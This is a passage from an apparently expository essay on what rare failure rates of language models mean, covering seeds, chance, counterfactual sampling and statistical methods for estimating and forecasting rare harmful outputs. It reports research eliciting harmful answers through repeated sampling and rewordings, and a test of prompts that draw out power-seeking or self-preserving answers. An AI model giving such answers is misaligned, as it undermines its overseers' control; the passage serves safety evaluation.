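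To support the idealized interpretation, Beckers imagines a model that takes its seed from the time of day. Someone runs a prompt on Tuesday and then asks which response a different prompt would most likely have produced. On the literal interpretation, the answer may change completely if the person adds "and if it had been Wednesday". Nobody who asks about a model's behaviour wants the answer to depend on the day of the week. Computer scientists already use the idealized interpretation for programs that make random choices, treating the choices as basic and ignoring how the machine makes them.

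But the idealized interpretation can be wrong about rare failures. In the vLLM test described earlier, imprecise random numbers kept a group of very rare tokens from ever being picked. The idealized interpretation would assign a positive probability to a failure that the running program may never produce. It also would not distinguish a service that draws fresh seeds from one that uses the same seed every time.

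Beckers accepts that the underlying computer is deterministic and argues that the idealized interpretation fits what people mean by a language model. This argument does not show that there are chances in the machine, since Schaffer could use the same interpretation as a convenient fiction.

### Whether a different prompt would also have failed

The choice of interpretation matters most when someone asks what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a response fails and the user wonders whether a differently worded prompt would have worked. Beckers's answer is to run the new prompt, x*. The probability that it would have failed is p(x*), and the failure on the old prompt does not change this probability.

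Chatzi and colleagues and, independently, Ravfogel and colleagues answer the question differently, as Beckers reports. They change only the prompt and keep each token's random number from the original run. Their method, the Gumbel-max trick, is mathematically equivalent to the race between tokens in vLLM's sampler. The new prompt changes the tokens' probabilities, and a new race with the same random numbers selects a token.

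Reusing the same random numbers keeps the imagined response close to the real one. Suppose the model originally sampled token A. Under the new prompt, token B can replace it only if the prompt raises B's probability relative to A's. Researchers call this property counterfactual stability. It helps to separate the effect of a prompt from chance, and related work uses the method to compare language models with fewer samples.

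The two approaches can give very different answers. In one of Beckers's examples, a model has 1,000 possible outputs, all equally likely under either of two prompts, and the first prompt produced output 1. With the random numbers held fixed, the second prompt would certainly have produced output 1 too, but on Beckers's approach the probability of that is one in a thousand. The same disagreement arises for a one-token response in service A that failed because of a one-in-a-million token, if rewording the prompt leaves every token's probability unchanged. Chatzi's and Ravfogel's method implies that the reworded prompt would have failed too, while Beckers's implies that it would almost certainly have succeeded.

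Beckers has several replies to the rival method. It includes the sampler in its description of the model, yet assumes that an engineer can swap one sampler for another and still have the same model. It also adds details that nothing in the evidence supports. Suppose there are three possible outputs, with these probabilities:

| Output | First prompt | Second prompt | Second prompt, after the first gave output 2 (Gumbel-max) |
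|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual stability rules out neither output 1 nor output 3, so Beckers sees no reason to move away from the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The shift to 0.35 and 0.65 comes only from the choice of the Gumbel-max method. Someone who wants stability can get it without that method by excluding the outputs that would violate it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Stability also doesn't help someone looking for an explanation, because they often want to find a small change in the prompt that leads to a very different response.

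Beckers is right that the failure probabilities of two prompts do not determine what the second would have done with the first one's random numbers. Even if both prompts fail on the same number of seeds, those seeds could be identical or entirely different. But this literal question has an answer for a program with a logged seed. Beckers considers the literal method impractical because a language model keeps no record of its computational steps, but an engine that logs its seeds and repeats its calculations exactly removes much of that difficulty. An engineer tracing a particular failure may well want the literal answer, while a user deciding how to word future prompts needs only p(x*).

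### What someone who knows the seed should believe

Lewis's Principal Principle, mentioned earlier in rough form, links chances to beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* gives a version that, for a failure F, becomes

C(F | Ch(F) = x and E) = x.

Here C is a reasonable person's confidence before seeing any evidence, Ch(F) is the chance of the failure F, and E is the rest of the person's evidence. The principle applies only if E is admissible, meaning it bears on whether F happens only by bearing on F's chance. Someone who knows that a prompt fails once in a million tries, and knows nothing else relevant, should have a confidence of one in a million that the next response will fail.

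A seed is usually inadmissible evidence. In the toy program, a person who knows only the prompt should have a confidence of 1/8 that the answer will be wrong. Learning that the seed is even should not change this, because one of the eight even seeds fails. Learning that the seed is 8 or higher should raise the person's confidence to 1/4, because two of those eight seeds fail. Learning that the seed is 12 should make the person certain of a wrong answer. The person then drops the figure of 1/8 because they have better information, and people without such information should keep it.

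The principle assumes a perfect reasoner, who sees at once what a seed leads to. A real user who reads "seed 2,718,281,828" but cannot run the model has learned nothing useful, and should keep their estimate of one in a million. Eagle says in *Probability and Randomness* that pseudorandom sequences are, for practical purposes, as good as random, even though chance does not produce them and they have an underlying pattern.

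Schaffer uses the principle to argue against deterministic chance. Lewis counted the laws and the whole history up to the present as admissible evidence. In a deterministic world, these together imply whether the response will fail, so a reasonable person who knew them would assign failure a probability of 0 or 1, and the chance must have the same value. Glynn, following the philosopher Carl Hoefer, answers that a history that implies the failure is inadmissible because it reveals the outcome directly and not through its chance. This seems the better reading of Lewis's definition, although Schaffer could object that it protects coarser chances by excluding more detailed evidence.

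Both sides still tell the user to be equally confident in a failure. On Schaffer's view, the chance of failure is either 0 or 1, and the user does not know which. If the user's confidence that the seed is a failing one is one in a million, their confidence in a failure is 0.000001 × 1 + 0.999999 × 0, which is again one in a million.

### Fixed seeds, clocks and physical noise

The source of the seed affects what a failure rate can mean, as three versions of service A show.

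Suppose the operator publishes a single seed and uses it for every response, on an engine that repeats its calculations exactly. Each prompt then either always fails or always succeeds. If the prompts have unrelated sets of failing seeds, the published seed will fail on about one prompt in a million, and service A will behave like service B. If all prompts share the same failing seeds, the published seed will fail on every prompt or, far more probably, on none. Leaving the seed out of the description does not restore a one-in-a-million chance of failure for each prompt, because the seed never varies. Anyone with a copy of the model can search for the failing prompts in advance.

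Suppose that the program reads its seed from a clock when a request arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if such a program starts at a chance moment, its output comes about by chance, even though a short program could reproduce it exactly. If earlier events determine when the user presses the key, Schaffer would again put the chance of failure at 0 or 1. For Glynn, the chance can still be one in a million, and the method of arbitrary functions explains why the failure frequency is close to that. This requires that the clock be fine enough and that users be unable to time their requests to hit a particular seed.

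A third operator takes each seed from physical noise, such as electrical noise in a circuit. If quantum events in the circuit have no determining cause, as the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics implies, then even Lewis and Schaffer can accept a one-in-a-million chance of failure, though they would say this chance lasts only until the program reads the seed. Lewis describes a similar case in which a person in a maze tosses a coin at every turning. The chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at the start, falls to 26% after some bad turns, and is 100% once the person gets there. On deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics, which some physicists prefer, the third operator is in the same position as the second.

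The table applies these views to one prompt in service A, before the program has the seed.

| Source of the seed | Chance of failure for Schaffer | Chance of failure for Glynn | The same prompt, sent again after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published fixed seed | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Fails again |
| Fine-grained clock | 0 or 1 if earlier events fix the start time | One in a million | Almost always succeeds |
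| Physical noise | One in a million if the noise is indeterministic | One in a million | Almost always succeeds |

### What the dispute changes in practice

The last column of the table is the same on every philosopher's view. An operator who gives each use a fresh seed should plan for the same number of failures whether or not any of them happen by chance in Schaffer's sense. A user who doesn't know the seed should trust a response to the same degree on any of these views. A security engineer needs to know how the service picks its seeds and who can predict them, and can find out without deciding whether determinism excludes chance.

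The dispute affects what people can truthfully say about a single use. Suppose a supplier promises that no use will have more than a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and one response fails. On Glynn's view, the supplier may have kept the promise, because unlikely things sometimes happen. On Schaffer's view, if the process was deterministic from the start, the chance of that failure was 1, so the supplier broke the promise. Any failure would break it, however rare failures were. A promise that at most one in a million of the possible seeds will produce a failure on any prompt means the same on both views.

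## Measuring per-prompt probabilities and the overall rate

A supplier who promises that no prompt fails on more than one in a million seeds is making a claim about p(x), and there are two ways to check it. A tester can send a prompt many times with fresh seeds and count the failures. This works for any kind of failure but takes a huge number of responses when failures are rare. An engineer with access to the model can instead calculate the exact probability of a given response from the probabilities of its tokens, which is quick but covers only one response at a time.

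### Counting failures over many responses

If a tester draws k independent responses to a prompt and m of them fail, the estimate of p(x) is m/k. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from p(x), is √(p(x)(1 − p(x))/k). When failures are rare, the standard error as a fraction of p(x) is roughly 1/√m. Ten failures in 10,000 responses give an estimate of one in a thousand, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in a thousand. Measuring a p(x) of one in a million to within about 10% takes a hundred failures, which requires about 100 million responses to a single prompt.

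Sampling only a few responses per prompt can also make unsafe prompts look safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes two tests of five models on 313 harmful requests. Each model answered each request once at temperature 0 in the first test and 10,000 times at temperature 1 in the second. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the first test and to 74.0% at least once in the second. It looked safer than Qwen 2.5 7B when each request had only a few responses, but less safe after about a thousand. The size of the increase is less certain than its direction because an automated judge labelled the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of requests at least one "harmful" answer in the second test.

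### Calculating the probability of one response

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(response) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

Suppose the response to the Australian prompt is "Sydney", a full stop and the marker that ends the response, with probabilities of 0.117, 0.9 and 0.95. The probability that the program gives this response is 0.117 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.1. The engineer already has the text, so the model can compute all the factors in a single pass, and this takes no more work even if the response has a probability of one in a trillion. The engineer must apply the same temperature and truncation as the service, and the small rounding differences described earlier still affect the result.

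However, a requirement such as "the answer must name the right capital" rules out many responses. "It's Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney, not Canberra" are failures too, and p(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all such responses. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with a 50,257-token vocabulary, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses. That is too many to check, so adding up the probabilities of known failing responses gives only a lower bound on p(x).

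Working out the probability that each partial response will end in failure does not provide a shortcut to p(x) either. For the empty response, this probability is p(x) itself, so the method is circular. The probability of a given kind of failure can be calculated exactly only when few responses count as failures of that kind, as with a multiple-choice question that the model answers with a single letter.

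### What the calculation does for single-case propensities

Token probabilities weaken Gillies's objection that nobody can test a claim about a single-case propensity. An engineer can calculate the probability of a response from its token probabilities even if the model has generated it only once, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone sends that prompt again. Miller's reply to Gillies had to assume that repeated trials all have the same propensity. With a language model, the engineer can check this assumption by comparing token probabilities across runs.

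Softmax determines what share of the range from 0 to 1 leads to each token, but this share is the token's long-run frequency only if the sampler's random numbers fall evenly over the range. Engineers check this by counting samples, as in the vLLM test where the sampler never chose any of a group of very rare tokens. They can test a sampler on many prompts and then apply the result to a prompt that occurs once, which is more than Gillies thought possible. Calculating a token's probability this way makes it testable for a single use, but doesn't show that it is a propensity, because a frequentist can accept the same number, and so can someone who thinks that determinism rules out chances.

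### Making a rare failure common and correcting for it

Importance sampling combines the two methods. The tester alters the model so that it fails often, counts the failures, and uses the token probabilities to correct for the alteration. Each failed response counts as

P(response in the real model) / P(response in the altered model)

of a failure. Suppose the alteration makes every failing response 100,000 times as likely and so raises p(x) from one in a million to one in ten. A thousand responses from the altered model will contain about 100 failures, each of which counts as 1/100,000. They add up to 0.001, and dividing by a thousand responses gives the correct p(x) of one in a million. Plain counting would almost certainly have found no failures in a thousand responses.

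*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. This method matched plain counting with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The researchers also used it to compare 25 rewordings of each request. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand for the most harmful rewording. Counting harmful answers among 10,000 responses could check the larger estimate but not the smaller one.

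Importance sampling can underestimate the probability of failure in a way the tester cannot detect from the sample. Suppose a model can fail in two equally likely ways and the alteration makes only one of them common. The tester will probably see only that kind of failure, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In the rare samples that include the other kind, its large weight makes the estimate jump.

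Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by retraining a copy of the model to fail more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 rare events in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Google model, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and had independent estimates to compare against. In the tests that were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain counting for events rarer than one in ten million, even with retraining included. After retraining, it needed only 128 responses per estimate on GPT-2 Small. For events this rare, 95% of its estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 200 million.

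Yang and colleagues also tested the method of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which starts with a finished response, repeatedly cuts it off at some point and regenerates the rest, and favours versions closer to the rare event. They found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000 with this method. A likely reason is that small edits seldom turn an ordinary response into a very different kind.

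Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events without altering the model. Their program generates thousands of responses in parallel and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, then copies texts in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many. Each text carries a weight, and the program adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is therefore right on average however badly the program groups the texts, although bad grouping makes it less precise.

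The gains were modest. For one story opening, a small model wrote a toxic continuation about 1.24 times in 100,000. The best version of the method needed about half as many responses as plain counting to reach the same precision. A version that sorted texts only by how toxic they already were did worse than plain counting. The reference figure of 1.24 came from only about 13 toxic stories among a million, so it could easily be off by a quarter.

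The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues reused old samples to estimate the probability of a broader class of toxic stories. Two methods that sample from an altered distribution, including the one from *Estimating Tail Risks*, underestimated it by about 60% because they had concentrated their sampling on the original class. Three of the four versions of the new method were off by about 2% or less.

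Most of these shortcuts need access to the model's weights or internal activity. The exceptions are the method that cuts off and regenerates responses and the version of Liu and colleagues' method that sorts texts only by toxicity, both of which need only a way to score texts and to make the model continue an unfinished response. A customer who can only send prompts and read finished responses has to sample responses and count the failures.

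### When only the prompt is random

Herbold and Lemmerich recommend stating which parts of the process a study fixes and which it varies. The studies above fix the prompt and vary the random numbers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead varied the prompt and ran models at temperature zero, so each prompt either always produced the unwanted output or never did, as in service B. The probability they estimated was the share of prompts that produced it.

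Their models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and the prompts were strings of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to find how often each token was the model's top choice. They then selected 256 tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and tested whether other methods could estimate these frequencies from only 65,536 runs. A one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are rough.

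Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling favours prompts likely to produce the target token. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity or its scores on ordinary prompts, then calculates how often that distribution would lead to the target. Both approaches were more accurate than plain counting, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling has to find prompts that produce the target, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the outputs as random makes it easy to estimate how often that hash would occur.

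Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the outputs they study are unrealistic, since a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, kept the same setting but criticised the scoring. Importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which the original score could not handle, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. A real assessor would not have those probabilities.

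Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six successive stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. When the score penalized both errors about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more, an activation-extrapolation method could score best because it tended to overestimate. Someone certifying a dangerous system might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

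### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

In ordinary use, both the prompt and the seed vary. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked what a small set of test prompts can reveal about a much larger number of later ones. Their "elicitation probability" is the probability that a response to a given prompt shows some unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour counts as a failure, this is p(x). They used it to define three measures of risk for n prompts:

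- The worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among the n prompts.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold, such as one half.
- The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each prompt gets one response, or 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

The measures bring out differences between the three services that the overall rate hides. The table gives their values for a million uses.

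| Service | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency (threshold 1/2) | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/1,000,000 | 0 | 63% |
| B | 1 if a bad prompt arrives (63% chance), otherwise 0 | 1/1,000,000 | 63% on average |
| C | 1/1,000 | 0 | about 63% |

If r is the overall failure rate, the aggregate risk averaged over the prompts that might arrive is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. It depends only on r, while the other two measures also depend on how unevenly the failures are spread.

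The forecasts rest on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. Jones and colleagues convert each p(x) to a score, −log(−log p(x)), and rank the test prompts by it. For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

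Suppose the top prompt in a hundred has a p(x) of 10⁻⁶ and the top prompt in a thousand has a p(x) of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The top prompt in 100,000 should then have a p(x) of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, although no test prompt came close to that.

In their main experiment, a version of Claude wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers calculated p(x) for four Anthropic models and used a test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so gives ordinary prompts as much influence as extreme ones. The table shows the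 average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extrapolation from the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The behaviour-frequency forecasts used the probability of a revealing keyword within a set answer, and the aggregate-risk forecasts reused some prompts to reach up to 500,000. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large but better than the baseline's factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues report that their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by far more. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is, and this happened with 34% of the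 forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline.

For most of these tests, p(x) was the probability of one fixed sentence, which the researchers could calculate exactly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* treats this handcrafted stand-in as a limitation that its own estimates of p(x) are meant to remove. Jones and colleagues pointed out that a model can give the same harmful information in many other words, so they ran a smaller test with 10,000 prompts. They drew 100 or sometimes 500 responses to each prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The average error for worst-query risk fell to 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. But probabilities large enough to show up in 100 responses are much easier to forecast, so this result provides little evidence about failures at one in a million.

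Jones and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt, such as an instruction to act as a health assistant, could lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

The paper lists several limits of its forecasts. A fit to ten values depends heavily on which prompts are in the test set, and a small test set may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The forecasts have no error ranges. The test prompts and later prompts came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt to the model. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, while a popular service may receive billions.

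A thousand test prompts from Service B would almost certainly all have a p(x) of zero, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. Extrapolation can predict a prompt that always fails only if other prompts have a p(x) between zero and one. That may be common when people ask for the same forbidden thing in different words. It is less likely for a fault triggered by one unusual string of characters.

### New prompts or more responses to the same ones

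A tester who wants only the overall rate has to choose between testing more prompts and sampling more responses per prompt. Suppose the tester draws n prompts independently from the operational profile, samples k responses to each with fresh seeds, and reports the share of all responses that fail. How precise is this estimate?

Take one prompt first. The share of its k responses that fail has an average of p(x) and a variance of p(x)(1 − p(x))/k. The prompt is itself a random draw, so p(x) varies too. By the law of total variance, the variance of the share is the variance of its average plus the average of its variance:

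Var p(x) + average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) / k.

The tester then averages over n independent prompts, which divides the variance by n:

variance of the estimate = (Var p(x) + average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) / k) / n.

The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from the seeds. More responses per prompt reduce only the second.

In service A, every prompt has the same p(x), so Var p(x) is zero and the variance is r(1 − r)/(nk). A repeat therefore reduces the variance as much as a new prompt does. In service B, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so p(x)(1 − p(x)) is zero for every prompt and the variance is r(1 − r)/n, which repeats don't reduce. In service C, the second term is about a thousand times as large as the first when k is 1, so repeats are nearly as useful as new prompts until k approaches a thousand.

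The table shows the standard error, as a percentage of the true rate, for a test with 100 million responses in total.

| Service | 1 response per prompt | 100 per prompt | 1,000 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 100% | 316% |
| C | 10% | 10.5% | 14% |

For the same total number of responses, using new prompts gives an estimate of the overall rate at least as precise as repeating prompts does. Repeats make sense when prompts are expensive to collect. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one response, the most economical number of responses per prompt is k = √(c × (average of p(x)(1 − p(x))) / Var p(x)). With c = 10, k is about 100 for service C. For service B the formula gives zero, so the tester should get one response to each prompt.

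*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, recommends both resampling answers and using token probabilities to make estimates more precise. It advises against changing the temperature for this purpose, which is sensible because a different temperature would change p(x) itself. Calculating p(x) exactly removes the second term, as an unlimited number of repeats would. The first term remains, so even exact values of p(x) for a thousand prompts give little information about the overall rate of a service like B.

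The first column of the table is the same for all three services because, when k is 1, the two terms add up to r(1 − r) however p(x) is distributed. The full distribution of results is also the same, because each test draws a new prompt and a new seed and fails with probability r, independently of the others. A tester who samples one response per prompt and records only successes and failures therefore cannot distinguish A, B and C with any number of tests.

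Two responses per prompt are enough in principle to tell the services apart. Both will fail for one prompt in a million in service B, one in a billion in service C and one in a trillion in service A. At these rates, testing random prompts is slow, and it is much quicker to start from a prompt that has already failed.

### How many failure-free uses support one in a million

An operator who has seen no failures can still estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. If each use fails independently with probability r, the chance that N uses all succeed is (1 − r)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ʳᴺ when r is small. For r = 1 in a million, this chance falls to 5% at about 3 million uses and to 1% at about 4.6 million. An operator therefore needs that many failure-free uses to support a rate below one in a million with 95% and 99% confidence, respectively. Ladkin and Littlewood give the general rule that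 supporting a rate below 10⁻ˣ requires 3 × 10ˣ failure-free uses for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%.

Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target. Strictly, it means that a service with a failure rate of one in a million or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. To calculate the probability that this particular service meets the target, the operator also needs to specify how plausible different failure rates were before the test.

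A service with a hundred million uses a day handles 3 million in about 43 minutes, but every response has to be checked. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures. If an automated judge misses half of them, 3 million apparently clean uses support an upper bound on the failure rate of two in a million, twice the bound with perfect detection. If it wrongly flags one good response in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms for people to examine.

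The uses must also come from the operational profile and include the conditions the service will meet. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Testing only with a good signal would not have revealed this dependence, however many runs succeeded.

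Independence fails when one use affects the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory and long chains of actions link the outcomes. Independence also fails when a tester reuses prompts. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 prompts a thousand times each and sees no failures in 3 million responses. This supports a rate below one in a million for a service like A, but for a service like B it counts as only 3,000 independent uses and supports a rate below one in a thousand. A service like B with a failure rate of one in 10,000, a hundred times the advertised figure, would pass the test 74% of the time.

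## What one observed failure shows under each reading

Suppose a supplier advertises a service as failing once per million uses. A bookkeeper sends it a long column of figures, and it returns the wrong total. The operator finds the prompt, the response and the seed in the log. Whether this failure counts against the supplier's claim depends on what the supplier meant by "once per million uses".

Someone must first confirm that the response is a failure. At one failure per million uses, an automated judge that wrongly flags one good response in 10,000 will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure, so a flagged response has only about a 1% chance of being a real failure. Zhao therefore distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one occurred. A wrong total is easy to check, so we can assume this failure is real.

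### Six things the supplier may have meant

| Claim | What one failure shows |
|---|---|
| The failure frequency approaches one in a million as uses continue forever | Nothing, since no finite record contradicts the claim |
| A stated batch of a million uses will contain at most one failure | The claim still stands, but a second failure would refute it |
| The service has a long-run propensity to fail once per million uses | Much after 1,000 uses, little after a million |
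| No prompt has a p(x) above one in a million | Little, if the failure turned up somewhere among a million prompts |
| This prompt has a single-case propensity of one in a million to fail | Only that p(x) is above zero |
| One seed in a million fails on this prompt, and this seed is not among them | The claim about this seed is false |

If a failure probability is a **limiting frequency**, any finite record is compatible with any limit, so even a thousand failures in the first thousand uses would not contradict the claimed probability. Even with a limit of zero, the service could fail infinitely often, for example on uses 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. People who quote a limit usually also expect the frequency to settle down fairly soon, but a record can count against that further claim only if the claim specifies a number of uses.

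**A count in a batch.** Suppose the supplier promises at most one failure in the million uses that begin on 1 January. Anyone with a complete record can check this without using probability. After the bookkeeper's failure, one more would break the promise, even if it was bad luck. Even if each use has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 26% of such batches will contain two or more failures, and the service has only about a 5% chance of keeping the promise for ten batches in a row.

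The supplier also has to specify the batch in advance. Failures on uses 900,000 and 1,100,000 fall in different batches if the count starts at the first use, but in the same batch if it starts at use 500,001.

Under the long-run propensity reading, if uses are independent and each fails with a probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% for 1,000 uses, 63% for a million and 95% for three million. A failure within the first 1,000 uses would therefore be a good reason to doubt the advertised rate, especially as a service that fails once per thousand uses would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in that span. After three million uses, at least one failure should be expected. Strictly, a long-run propensity claim concerns the frequency in a very long series, so these percentages depend on the added assumption that the uses are independent and alike.

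An observed failure has to be judged against the total number of uses across all users. Suppose a thousand firms each watch their first 1,000 uses. If the advertised failure rate of one in a million is correct, there is still a 63% chance that at least one firm sees a failure in those million uses. That firm, looking only at its own records, will think the supplier understated the rate.

The chance of seeing a failure also depends on whether failures are independent. If users always resend a failed prompt once and it always fails again, failures come in pairs. The same overall rate then gives only a 39% chance of at least one failure in a million uses.

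Even if no prompt has a failure probability p(x) above one in a million, a failure can be likely over many uses. If every prompt is exactly at that ceiling, a million uses have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the chance of at least one harmful response could also be high even though no single prompt was likely to produce one.

The failure of the bookkeeper's prompt is weak evidence against a one-in-a-million ceiling on its chance of failing, since the operator is looking at this prompt only because it failed. Similarly, a lottery win is improbable for any given ticket, but it doesn't show that the winner cheated. If someone had named the prompt beforehand and sent it once, a failure would have been strong evidence against the ceiling.

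The ceiling on p(x) is a much stronger claim than an overall rate of one in a million because it doesn't depend on which prompts people send. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that a well-aligned model should keep severe misbehaviour rare under every prompt distribution they construct. A low enough ceiling would guarantee this for any distribution.

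Under the single-case propensity reading, the claim is only about the bookkeeper's prompt, and the failure rules out only p(x) = 0. If the service samples without truncation, the operator could have ruled out zero before the failure (imprecise random numbers aside), because softmax gives every failing response some probability. If the service truncates, the failure shows that at least one failing response still has a nonzero probability after truncation.

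Gillies had this sort of case in mind when he called single-case claims untestable. One or two more responses may not settle the matter either, since *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that three or fewer responses per prompt cannot establish reliability.

**A particular seed.** One wrong total refutes the claim that this prompt never fails with this seed. It also shows that the prompt and seed will produce the same failure every time the set-up is the same. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that even ordinary software failures can be hard to reproduce, because they may depend on conditions such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. For a language model, the batch is one such condition, so the refutation applies to the seed and the whole set-up together.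 Philosophers who disagree about deterministic chance can all accept this refutation.

### The chance that the same prompt fails again

The bookkeeper probably wants to know how likely the model is to fail again if it is given the same prompt with a fresh seed, and none of these answers gives that probability.

Observed failures have what statisticians call size bias, since prompts with a high p(x) produce more than their share of them. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) explains this bias using a bus stop. For someone who turns up at an arbitrary moment, the chance of arriving during a long gap between buses is greater than the fraction of gaps that are long, because long gaps take up more of the day.

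A use brings prompt x and then fails with probability w(x) · p(x), where w(x) is the share of uses in which people send x. The overall failure rate, r, is the sum of these products. Among all failures, the share that come from prompt x is therefore

w(x) · p(x) / r.

If the operator sends x again with a fresh seed, the new response fails with probability p(x). Averaging this over the prompts that failures come from gives

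chance of failing again = Σ (w(x) · p(x) / r) · p(x) = (average of p(x)²) / (average of p(x)),

where both averages weight each prompt by how often people send it. The three services, which spread the same overall rate over all prompts (A), a few that always fail (B) or a risky thousandth (C), give very different results.

| Service | Average of p(x) | Average of p(x)² | Chance of failing again |
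|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| B | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| C | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a thousand |

In service B, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing and the ratio is 1. Arratia and colleagues give this as a standard case of size bias, which leaves only the 1s when a quantity can only be 0 or 1.

After one observed failure, the chance that the model fails again on the same prompt is r + Var(p(x))/r, where r is the overall failure rate and p(x) is the probability of failure on prompt x. This chance is higher than r whenever some prompts are riskier than others.

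### The same formula in safety engineering

Engineers derived this result decades ago for a different purpose. Some safety systems run several programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification, in the hope that they will not all fail at once. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee imagined choosing each program at random from all those that programmers might write, and considered the share of such programs that fail on each input. They proved that two programs chosen independently will fail independently only if this share is the same for practically every input. Otherwise, they tend to fail on the same inputs.

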